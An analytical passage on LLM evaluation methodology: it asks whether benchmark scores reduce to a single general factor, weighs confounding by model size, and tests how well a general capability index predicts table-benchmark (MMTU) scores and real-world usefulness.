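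Factor analysis is a method from psychology for identifying a few hidden abilities that could account for many test scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks, none of them on tables. Epoch AI's analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, also found one large component. A second component, which separates models that are good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and mathematics, was barely distinguishable from noise.

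Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that a dominant factor often reflects the size of the models rather than a single ability. Among children aged 3 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both grow with age. In the same way, two separate skills will look like one if larger models are better at both. Kearns therefore built a statistical model that treats size as a cause of the abilities and keeps it separate from them. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than observational scaling laws, which condense a language model's known benchmark scores into a few numbers and predict its other scores from those.

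The Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which allows a rough comparison with table scores. The index covers 16 of the models on MMTU's leaderboard. Across these models, the correlation between the index and the MMTU score is 0.91, so the index accounts for about 82% of the variation in MMTU scores.

However, the 16 models form two groups. The ten reasoning models all have an index above 140, and the six chat models, mostly older, are all below 134. A correlation across two groups this different will be high on almost any task. Epoch AI makes the same point about benchmarks that span several years. Among the ten reasoning models alone, the correlation is only 0.61, which would leave more than 60% of the variation unexplained.

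Much of that remainder comes from one model. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B has a higher index than Grok-3 mini (145 against 141) but a lower MMTU score (52.9% against 64.5%). Leaving Qwen out raises the correlation from 0.61 to 0.80. Qwen did especially badly on column relationships and data cleaning. It may be worse at those tasks, or its long replies may have run out of time or ended in the wrong format. If the replies were the problem, the extra information in the table score would mostly be about the test setup. Even with Qwen included, there are only ten models, so the measured correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.9.

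Category scores are probably more informative than the total score. Among the nine best models on MMTU, Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best at data cleaning (54.6%) and the worst at joins (71.3%). No single general score could predict both results. However, the two join tasks have only 624 questions in total, so the exact order of the models on joins is uncertain.

For users, it matters more whether a table score predicts success in real data work. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests, names two properties that a useful score should have. The first is criterion validity, which means the score is related to an outcome outside the test. The second is incremental validity, which means the score improves predictions of that outcome even when the model's general ability is already known. The study describes the link between academic scores and practical usefulness as largely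 unexplored.

To test incremental validity for tables, researchers would need a group of models, their general and table scores, and a record of how often professionals could use each model's work without correcting it. Table scores would be worth having if adding them to general scores improved predictions of that rate for models left out of the calculation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) follows a similar plan for economic benchmarks, with 421 model configurations. It finds that predictive tests can disagree with structural tests, which check whether scores divide into separate factors. A table benchmark could therefore improve predictions without adding a separate factor, or the reverse.

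The closest thing to encouraging evidence comes from a 2026 project, described in the same paper, that built benchmarks for particular occupations and checked how well they predicted results on GDPval, a test in which judges compare a model's work with that of specialists. In most comparisons, the occupational benchmarks predicted those results at least as well as general benchmarks did. However, the project compared only ten models, and GDPval is itself a benchmark, though a more realistic one than most.

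Direct evidence on tables is hard to find, but some models have been run on several table tests. Pan and colleagues ran four models, from Gemini 3 Pro down to a small Qwen model, on both Wikipedia tables and industrial ones. The models ranked in the same order on both, but scored 24 to 29 points lower on the industrial tables. The Illinois team's SQL model had a larger drop from BIRD to Spider 2.0, as did Claude Opus 5.5 from browser tasks to professional workbooks. A large lead on one table test is therefore some evidence of a lead on another, but not of a similar score, even when both test the same kind of work.
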